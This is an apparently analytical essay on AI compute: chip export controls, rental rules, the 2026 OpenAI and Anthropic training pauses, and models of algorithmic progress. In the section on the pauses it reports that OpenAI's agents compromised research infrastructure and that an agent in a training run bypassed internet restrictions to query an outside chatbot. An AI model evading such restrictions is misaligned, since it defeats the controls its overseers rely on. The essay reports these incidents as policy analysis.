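Some chips did arrive later. By November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Financial Express, and Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) in the quarter to October 25. Another 600,000 or so H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. Selling all of those in that quarter would imply a price of at most $4,000 each, which is far too low, so Nvidia must have booked most of them in other quarters or not sold them yet.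 Most of them may come from the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock at the end of 2025.

Those 600,000 chips equal about 3% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Ornn's measure of H200 rents rose 160% between January and October, so other customers would probably have used the chips. Trade restrictions here seem to have reduced the world's deployed compute instead of moving it. China's restriction mattered most, though. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

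### Rented capacity and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese developer that can't import a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that Chinese companies have used data centers in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia for training. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was one supplier of remote access. These rentals weaken the effect of chip controls on Chinese developers, even if no restricted chip enters China.

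On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against such rentals. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a seller now needs a license to send covered chips to any data center worldwide that will give Chinese-headquartered companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. At 40% utilization for 100 days, 750 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Renting below the threshold is therefore enough for small models and experiments but not for a frontier run.

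The rule also requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Commercial recommender systems are exempt from the limit on remote access. A Chinese company could therefore move its recommenders to foreign data centers and free up chips at home for language models.

By December 2026 it was too early to see the rule's effect, because data centers that already served Chinese companies had 90 days from its effective date to get a license. A later study could compare Chinese developers that relied on rented foreign chips with those that relied on chips in China. Both groups share a government and a home market, so the assumption of parallel trends would be easier to defend for them than for China and the United States. But developers that lose foreign capacity will try to buy or rent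 chips in China, which would leave fewer for the second group.

The rule's effect on the world total depends on whether other buyers take the chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 to $62 billion the next year, or 10 to 14% of its current annual rate. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the rule would not affect revenue because of the backlog of orders for newer chips, according to The Vanguard USA. She also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but did not explain why.

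If Kress is right, the rule will reduce Chinese developers' compute and leave world sales unchanged, as in the worked example. That would be strong evidence that supply limits the total. Nvidia has an interest in reassuring its shareholders, but its revenue in 2027 will test the claim.

### The 2026 training pauses

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic changed how developers used compute while chip supply continued. OpenAI's pause began after it discovered on July 20 that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure during a cyberattack on the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for training, then restored it with restrictions.

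| Restriction at OpenAI | When it ended |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on September 1 |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, paused after a new incident on September 20 | October 1 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on the results. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." It gave the August 28 restart date in *Path to Astra* (2026).

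The first restrictions and the next ones had different effects on how the freed chips were used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that RL compute fell sharply after July 20, while teams rebuilt their workflows. The data cover only RL, so some of the freed chips may have been idle or used for other research. On August 7, OpenAI added restrictions to Astra, its next model, because of signs that it could carry out dangerous cyberattacks. In the following week, the number of GPUs working on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the number working on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss.

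These percentages imply that total compute fell by about 2%. If Astra-class work started with 100 units, it lost 59.2, and other models gained about 50. That was a 17.2% increase for the other models, so they started with about 293 units. The total therefore fell from about 393 units to about 384. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* summed this up as "The compute moved rather than stopped."

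OpenAI reached the same conclusion, and the data support it for that week. They don't show that the reassigned chips were as useful in their new work, since researchers would normally have given them to Astra first. OpenAI also needed compute to serve customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September 11 the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra's users needed so much capacity. It is less clear whether OpenAI could quickly move chips from a secured research cluster to serving customers.

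The new safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, so a fixed number of chips can do about 17% less of that work. A safety measure can therefore both slow training and raise demand for hardware, because a developer needs more chips to keep training at the same pace.

### Delayed training and lost training

OpenAI restarted its largest planned run, so its statements suggest that it delayed the run rather than canceling it. If the hold began on July 20, it lasted 39 days. While frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a 39-day delay leaves a developer about 16% below where it would have been on a given date, and a two-week delay about 6% below. Epoch AI's interval for annual growth is 4 to 6 times, so neither delay would stand out in the yearly data. OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI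 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra's training run was the company's largest so far, with more than 100,000 GPUs.

In the September incident, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, paused similar work and said it would not resume training the model involved, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The compute already used on that model was a permanent loss because it produced no finished product, although researchers may still have learned from it.

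The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the wider pause lasted 11 days, and that OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. OpenAI did not disclose this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders who assumed during those three weeks that the pause was continuing would have overestimated its effect.

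OpenAI's posts about the pauses discuss training and safeguards but not chip purchases. Nvidia's revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter in the three months to October 25, which include most of the pauses. The increase is weak evidence about OpenAI's orders, because OpenAI is one customer among many and most of the chips sold in that quarter were in production or on order before July. A company with multiyear compute contracts would have little reason to cancel them over a delay of a few weeks.

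Anthropic can't serve as an untouched comparison group. On August 19, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause. But on August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would therefore understate the effect of pausing. The two companies' compute was also growing at different rates.

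Anthropic had another interruption in June, when the Commerce Department required licenses before the company could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell foreign users from Americans, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. This export control reduced what Anthropic could sell with its chips without reducing how many chips it could get. Its quarterly compute bill still rose from a reported $6 billion or so in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. Existing contracts probably explain much of that increase, so the bill would be slow to reflect any change in Anthropic's plans.

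The pauses show how restrictions affected compute use at a developer that expected to resume soon, but not what would happen to global chip production if developers wanted less compute for years.

### Would a longer pause let compute build up?

Critics of pauses argue that chips keep accumulating while training stops. When the pause ends, developers can jump straight to the run size they would have reached anyway, skipping the intermediate models that would have revealed problems. In discussions of AI safety, this stock of unused compute is called an overhang.

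The size of the jump would depend on how the pause affected chip purchases. Suppose a developer's fleet and its largest run normally grow fourfold a year. The developer stops large runs for one year, after which its fleet again grows fourfold a year. The largest run possible at the start is counted as 1.

| Fleet growth during the pause | Largest run when the pause ends | Largest run a year later |
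|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, as without a pause | 4 | 16 |
| Twofold | 2 | 8 |
| None | 1 | 4 |

In the first row, the pause has no lasting effect on run size, and the developer goes from 1 to 4 in one step. In the second row, runs are half as large as they would otherwise have been for as long as growth stays fourfold.

A chip that sits idle for a day can't do that day's work later, so experiments that developers skip during a pause remain undone until someone runs them. The loss is smaller if developers keep buying chips during the pause, because the larger fleet can make up the work faster. With fourfold annual growth, the fleet would do as much work in the first five months after a year-long pause as it could have done during the pause.

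The more serious reply is that purchases would not continue. A long pause would lower the revenue that developers and their lenders expect, so developers would order fewer chips and suppliers would build less. Orders would fall less if everyone expected the pause to end on a known date, because developers would want their chips ready for the restart. If the pause limited only training, customers would also keep paying for existing models, and developers might keep buying chips for inference and later use them for training.

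OpenAI's data for August fit part of each side's case. The chips stayed in place, so the company could restart its largest run quickly, as the overhang argument predicts. But most of the compute taken from Astra went to other models, so research continued during the pause. OpenAI concludes that debates about the pace of AI should also cover how developers use compute that new controls restrict. None of the 2026 pauses lasted long enough to show whether developers would have canceled orders, which is the main point in dispute.

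If a long pause reduced demand, data center owners would cut prices before switching off many machines, as chip plant owners would. Smaller companies and researchers could then afford more compute. A pause that binds only the leading developers would therefore shift compute to everyone else, and some of them might use it to train large models.

### Renting Colossus 1

Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 moved about 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI to Anthropic without changing the world total. That would raise Anthropic's compute by about 25% from its level at the end of 2025 and cut xAI's by nearly half. The gap between the two companies would change by twice the amount transferred, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents.

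The price suggests that Anthropic badly wanted immediate capacity. According to Epoch AI, it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, about twice what it spent on all its compute in 2025. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract, $15 billion would rent about 730,000 H100s for a year. At the maximum price, Anthropic would be paying more than that rate unless the deal included more than 400,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2.

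Anthropic was looking for compute before the rental because demand had outgrown its supply. Its annualized revenue had already jumped from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Crediting the rental with all of Anthropic's later growth would confuse the effect of the extra compute with the effect of the demand that led to the deal.

The deal could still change total compute indirectly. If xAI had been using only some of Colossus 1, the deal brought idle chips into use. The rent could also help pay for the expansion of Colossus 2, which xAI planned to bring to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That expansion would add to world compute only if it led suppliers to make more chips. Otherwise, other buyers would get fewer.

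### The Texas grid pause

In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centers. The pause limited power only in Texas, so data centers elsewhere look like a natural comparison group. Within Texas, it most affected projects that still needed approval, while data centers already connected to the grid could keep running.

Spillover is likely here too, because developers can move their projects to other states. Suppose Texas and the rest of the country would each have added 100 units of data center capacity without the pause. The pause stops 20 units in Texas, and developers build 12 of them in other states. Texas then adds 80 units and the other states add 112, so difference-in-differences estimates an effect of −32 units, although Texas lost only 20 and the country as a whole lost 8.

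A local pause can also affect one developer more than it affects total compute growth. A company whose next large site is in Texas may be delayed by a year, while its rivals use the chips it can't install. The company could avoid some of the delay by generating its own power, if the rules allow that.

The pause may not be independent of demand either, since officials are more likely to stop approvals when requests for data center power exceed what the grid can easily supply. If so, comparing Texas with states that have few applications would confuse the effect of the pause with the effect of the boom that preceded it. It would be better to compare Texas projects approved shortly before August with similar projects that were next in line. Data centers take one to two years to build, so the pause would take time to affect the number of running chips, and a drop in deployed compute in late 2026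 would almost certainly have another cause.

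## Whether capability gains come from more hardware or different use of it

During its 2026 pause, OpenAI took chips from one model and moved most of them to other models within a week. Developers routinely reassign chips in less dramatic ways, and dividing the same chips better can produce a more capable model. If capability would keep rising on a fixed stock of chips, shortages of memory or packaging matter less for AI progress than for compute growth.

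### Dividing compute among training, research and serving

Developers use compute for final training runs, inference and experiments. The experiments include small trial runs, generating synthetic training data and training models they never release. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, a 60–40 split.

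Final training runs take a small part of the research budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
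| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu used the number of operations needed to train each released model to calculate GPU-hours at a plausible utilization, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40% of its training compute went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%.

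The shares measure spending, and experiments usually have lower chip utilization than final runs. If experiments ran at half the utilization of final runs, final runs that received 10% of spending would account for about 18% of the operations.

With a share this low, a developer can make its final runs much larger without buying chips, but each doubling takes a larger fraction of the compute left for experiments. Suppose final runs start at 10% of its research compute. Doubling that to 20% cuts the compute for experiments by only 11%. Doubling again to 40% cuts the remainder by a quarter, and a third doubling to 80% cuts it by two thirds. Final runs are then eight times as large, which equals about 15 months of growth at the fivefold annual trend, and only 20% of research compute is left for experiments.

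Developers could give up experiments more easily if they could copy what others had learned. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs is consistent with this, since a company behind the frontier can skip some dead ends, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI notes that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying evidently doesn't remove most of the cost.

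### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT model had taken more than its predecessor. GPT-5 nevertheless scored much higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests. Epoch AI gives it 150.0 and GPT-4.5 137.6. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so GPT-5's 12.4-point lead equals almost a year of progress.

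The improvement came largely from post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found reinforcement learning methods that produce reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget.

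OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and compute for experiments to do so while competitors were gaining on it. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI was alarmed because GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

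In a discussion of GPT-4.5 summarized by Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, OpenAI staff said they were "no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce" and that good data had become scarcer. Their account is compatible with Epoch AI's if OpenAI had enough chips for one large pre-training run but too few for the experiments that large-scale post-training needs.

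OpenAI used its compute differently for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but it also had more of it. Its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The comparison therefore doesn't show that OpenAI made progress without more hardware.

Savings of this kind are also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If pre-training stays at $200 million, the first tenfold increase in post-training, from $2 million to $20 million, raises the cost of the run by 9%. The second raises it by another 82%, and the third multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore expected the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. This expectation was correct for GPT-6 Astra, whose training run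 was OpenAI's largest so far.

### Why a steady trend fits more than one explanation

A simple model of capability has one term for compute and one for everything else that improves with time:

log Y = a × log C + b × t.

The number a measures how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and b measures how much it would rise each year if compute stayed the same. If log compute grows at a steady yearly rate g, capability grows by a × g + b each year. Because compute and time rise together, data from a period of steady growth can be used to estimate only that sum, not a and b separately. Statisticians call this problem collinearity.

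Suppose Y is the length of task that a model can complete, and it has grown eightfold a year while compute grew fourfold. With logs to base 2, g is 2 and the sum ag + b is 3. One analyst's estimates of 1.25 for a and 0.5 for b fit this past growth exactly, but so do another's estimates of 0.25 for a and 2.5 for b.

| Growth in compute per year | Growth in task length if a = 1.25, b = 0.5 | Growth in task length if a = 0.25, b = 2.5 |
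|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, as before | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Twofold | 3.4-fold | 6.7-fold |
| None | 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold |

A slowdown in chip supply would nearly stop progress according to the first analyst and do little harm according to the second.

Some models depart from the trend by using unusually much or little compute for their date. These departures could identify a and b if they were random, but developers choose them. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises this problem for *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used hundreds of published models to estimate how quickly better methods reduced the need for compute. If developers with the best methods also use the most data, the estimate will overstate the effect of data and understate that of methods. If good methods allow them to use less, the errors are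 reversed. GPT-5 fits the second pattern, since OpenAI used less training compute because it had a better method.

The errors can be large. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45% a year, but the method estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Experiments that hold the training method fixed also find that more data helps far more than the observational estimates imply. At face value, this difference means the 2024 study overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold, although Whitfill warns that the two kinds of study differ in other ways.

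One way to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods is to compare models that share a method and differ only in size. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this with three generations of Meta's Llama models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave 179 models a capability score based on 38 tests, then measured how much the score rose with training compute within each Llama generation. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 to the score (0.168 per unit of natural log compute). Finally, they subtracted the effect of compute from the scores of leading models and attributed the rest to better methods.

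By this calculation, the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year, but the estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold. The slope from Llama 3.1 is much lower than the slope from Llama 2, so using it attributes far more of the progress to better methods. With compute held fixed, the score would rise by about 0.3 a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, compared with the frontier's actual rise of 0.55 a year. Better methods could therefore account for anywhere from less than a fifth to about nine tenths of the progress.

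### The compute inside algorithmic progress

Even a precise estimate of b would not measure developers' ingenuity, because better methods may themselves depend on compute. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* lists three possible sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insight, which needs no hardware; large computers, without which some methods are not worthwhile; and the many experiments it takes to find good methods. In chess programs and several other fields, algorithms have improved about as fast as hardware. The last two sources give a reason for the two rates to match, but insight alone does not.

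Denain and Wu's figures show how much developers spend on experiments. The evidence that some methods depend on scale comes mainly from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025). They tried to explain the 2024 study's finding that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

In one study, researchers removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the tested improvements made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Multiplying the individual savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

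The researchers then trained both designs at several sizes. The advantage of the transformer, which replaced the LSTM, grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. The researchers extrapolated to the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP of a typical notable model in 2023 and estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which also matters more at larger scale, cut it by another factor of 3.7. On a log scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total saving that the researchers could account for.

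If that is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of new ideas is a few old ideas that help more as compute grows. The measured rate of algorithmic progress then depends on which older model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with a later improvement called mixture of experts. Compared with LSTMs, the series gains about 63% in efficiency a year. Compared with ordinary transformers of the same size, it is always twice as efficient, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

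The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent much less effort on tuning LSTMs for large scale than on tuning transformers, and the study leaves out the reasoning methods that developers introduced in 2024. But the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when the estimated difference in scaling between the designs was raised or lowered by 25%.

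The 88% should be credited to both the invention of the transformer and the added compute that made it more useful. As with orders and production capacity, neither would have produced the result alone. *Algorithmic progress in language models* treated the transformer as a fixed sevenfold saving in compute and attributed about 20% of all algorithmic gains to it. Gundlach and colleagues let its advantage grow with compute and attributed 72% to it. Neither estimate measures how slower growth in chip production would have affected progress, though the second analysis suggests that better methods would have contributed less.

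A chip shortage could also delay discoveries. If an important method looks unremarkable at small scale, only a developer with spare compute will find out that it works. This gives the largest developers an advantage beyond their ability to do larger final training runs.

### A model in which progress follows compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use this dependence to forecast AI capability. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a given reliability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year.

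Their model makes four assumptions:

- Time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A.
- Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on experiment compute E and on how good they already are: dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ. If β is positive, each further percentage improvement gets harder.
- Time horizon and research compute have both grown at constant rates.
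- Training and experiments take constant shares of research compute.

Let γ be the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. Since effective compute is a product, its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of C and A, so

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

Dividing the second assumption by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom grow equally fast, so β times the growth of A must equal λ times the growth of E. Algorithms therefore grow at λ/β times the rate of experiment compute. C and E both grow at the same rate g as total research compute, which leaves

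growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

If compute growth halves, growth in time horizon eventually halves too. In terms of the earlier equation, the model sets b to zero, because nothing improves in the long run unless compute grows.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and they cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, the multiplier on g is about 0.89. If compute grew fourfold a year, the time horizon would grow 3.4-fold a year, close to METR's trend. If compute doubled each year, the time horizon would grow 1.9-fold a year.

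### What the evidence for the model can show

The researchers tested whether γ is constant, using models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the training method stays almost the same while compute varies, which avoids much of the selection problem. A single slope fitted 30 data points well, explaining 91% of the variation within groups, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for smaller and larger models having trained on similar amounts of text. The test covered about four orders of magnitude of compute.

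Most of the time horizons in the test were inferred from other tests, and the few measured directly were not held to METR's usual standards. The largest models also did slightly worse than a straight line predicts. More importantly, the test concerns the effect of training compute with the method held fixed, so it provides no evidence that experiment compute determines how fast methods improve. A halving of growth depends on that claim. The researchers acknowledge that other models would also predict a constant γ.

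OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, as reported in 2025, imply that compute will grow at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. On the old trend, AI systems could do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. With slower compute growth, the model projects that this will happen in 2033. At 80% reliability, the projected delay for one-month tasks is seven years.

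The delay is longer at 80% because a model's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% one, so it has further to go when the slowdown begins. Suppose the growth rate halves after three years. A milestone that was four years away at the original rate would then take five years to reach, and one that was seven years away would take 11.

The projected dates already look too late. Globaia, a research organization, reports that METR measured a 50% time horizon of roughly 17 hours in April 2026, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Even at the older rate of doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach a working month in early 2028. If it gets closer to a month before compute growth slows, the delays from that slowdown should also be shorter.

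Including human researchers in the model makes little difference. When Whitfill and colleagues let algorithmic progress depend on both staff and compute, halving compute growth reduced growth in time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. When they let the returns to compute diminish, the delays grew, with one-week tasks at 50% reliability arriving seven years late instead of two. In both cases, they assume that AI systems do not do the research themselves. If AI systems did, methods could improve much faster than experiment compute grows.

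### Models with a weaker link to compute

The AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI could automate AI research, gives labor, including AI labor, a larger role. Based on interviews and a survey of researchers, it estimates that ten times as much experiment compute yields about 2.5 times as much research effort. This implies that doubling experiment compute raises research effort by about 32%, and halving it lowers effort by about 24%.

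This is more consistent with Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model than it seems. An estimate of 2.5-fold for a tenfold increase means λ is about 0.4, but their long-run result depends on λ/β, which is still 0.95 if β is 0.42. Compute can therefore have a weak immediate effect on research but a strong effect on progress over many years. The larger disagreement is over whether more labor can keep methods improving when compute does not grow.

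A July 2026 analysis used the AI Futures Model to estimate the effect of a developer suddenly losing 90% of its research compute. It assumed that the developer cut compute for experiments, automated researchers and training equally. Progress between the same two levels of capability took about six times as long in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The baseline was a developer whose compute stayed at its old level, so the slowdown would be larger relative to one whose compute kept growing.

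The cut does damage in two ways. Research effort falls, which slows the improvement of algorithms. The developer also trains with less compute, so it needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and those are harder to find. If k is the factor by which compute falls and m the factor by which research effort falls, the slowdown in the long run is approximately

N = (m × k^β)^(1 / (1 + β)).

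For a tenfold cut with m equal to 2.5, the slowdown depends on β:

| β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.5-fold |
| 1 | 5-fold |
| 2 | 6.3-fold |
| Very large | 10-fold |

A real developer would probably not cut everything equally, and could do better than the model predicts by protecting its most useful experiments. On the other hand, the model treats all training as one continuous run, so the developer never has to start from scratch, which would be especially slow with a tenth of the compute.

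The effect of stopping compute growth can depend heavily on when it stops. In one run of the AI Futures Model, an automated coder (a system that can take over a developer's programming) arrives in 2030. Its arrival slips to 2039 if training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, but only to early 2031 if they stop growing at the start of 2029. The later stop causes less delay because the developer already has most of the chips it would have used anyway.

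Compute still plays a large role in these results. In the modelers' rough calculation, experiment compute accounts for about 70% of current growth in research effort. All the models take their key parameters from surveys or a few model families, so their shared result that a compute slowdown would matter is more reliable than any of the delays they estimate.

### The acceleration of 2024

The record of capability gains shows one large change of pace. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration of 40%, beginning in October 2024. Epoch AI also tested how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and three of four capability measures pointed to an acceleration.

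Some of the apparent acceleration could be an artifact. Ho and colleagues found the same April break, with the trend rising from 0.352 to 0.689 a year on their scale. But when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. The index is also very uncertain before 2023. *General capability*, a forum essay, adds that the size of a point depends on modeling assumptions, so a 10-point gain may not mean the same thing at different levels. A real acceleration is still likely, because several measures moved in the same direction.

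More compute in final training runs can't explain the acceleration in capability gains. On Ho and colleagues' scale, each unit of natural log compute adds 0.168, so fivefold annual growth in compute adds about 0.27 a year. Adding another 0.337 a year would have required compute to grow about 37-fold annually. Actual growth was far slower. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs kept growing, but they did not produce the best models.

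The timing instead suggests that the gains came from new training methods. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. These figures probably overstate the effect of reasoning, because developers put most of their effort into reasoning models once those models worked.

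Reasoning also came too late to explain the whole acceleration. The estimated break is in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data, the best score without reasoning rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 between March 2023 and February 2024. By October 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 134.3. GPT-4.5, helped by a much larger training run, reached 137.6 in February 2025. The error ranges on individual scores are several points wide, so the flat year may be partly noise, but something other than reasoning was probably improving models in the middle of 2024.

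More hardware may still have contributed in ways that final training runs don't show. The AI computing capacity sold each quarter grew about sixfold during 2023, faster than at any time since. After a delay for installation and research, those chips could have run the experiments that produced the new methods. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, which the index doesn't count. A developer with too few chips might have discovered the reasoning methods but been unable to offer the models widely.

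The most plausible explanation is that new methods started the acceleration and a growing supply of chips let developers exploit them. The acceleration is hard to explain if progress is strictly proportional to compute. Under that assumption, METR's 40% faster growth would have required growth in research compute to rise from fourfold to sevenfold a year. OpenAI's spending on research compute less than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and cheaper chips would have made up only part of the difference.

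In 2026 the same attribution problem began to matter for Anthropic's safety policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes one of the company's thresholds, which requires both that AI capabilities improve at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI and that automated research, rather than more staff or compute, plausibly caused much of the doubling. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

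That estimate is relevant to the first condition but does not show whether the second holds, because Anthropic's spending on compute was also growing fourfold a year. The AI Futures relation implies that a fourfold increase in experiment compute raises research effort about 1.7-fold, although part of that increase only offsets ideas getting harder to find. Records of which experiments Anthropic ran, and how many chips and how much human work each used, would help separate the effects of automation from those of hardware. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

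## What forecasting models take as given

A forecast of compute can turn out right even if the forecaster is wrong about what drives compute growth. Every forecasting model takes some quantities as given and calculates the others. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of time horizons, for example, takes compute growth as given, so it can be used to estimate how a slowdown would affect capability but not what would cause one. To predict the effect of a cut in chip orders, a model must include orders as a variable that affects deliveries.

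Forecasts of compute itself mostly use one of four types of model.

| Model | Taken as given | Worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Past growth rates | Future chips, cost and power |
| Ceiling model | Growth in supplies of power, chips and data | Largest feasible training run |
| Investment model | Returns to AI and the cost of expanding quickly | Spending and compute |
| Lead-time model | Delay at each scale, and investors who wait for results | When compute reaches a given size |

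### Extending a trend

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* fits exponential trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips in these systems grew 1.6-fold a year, the cost of their hardware 1.9-fold and their power needs about twofold. The study extends these trends from xAI's Colossus, which in March 2025 had 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of 300 megawatts. If the trends continue, the leading system in 2030 would have about 2 million chips and about $200 billion of hardware, and would need 9 gigawatts of power.

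The study attributes past growth mainly to a surge in AI investment, which paid for better systems that attracted users and further investment. But the projection has no term for investment. Its growth rates reflect the combined effects of larger budgets, faster chips and expanding factories from 2019 to 2025. The projection therefore assumes that the mix of these causes stays the same, or that any change in one offsets a change in another.

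The study tests whether the trends can continue by comparing them with separate estimates of supply. World production of AI chips could reach 7.4 million to 144 million a year by 2030, so the leading system would need 1 to 27% of a year's output. The study describes both that share and the cost as feasible. According to the study, one site probably could not get 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors, so developers will probably spread training over several sites.

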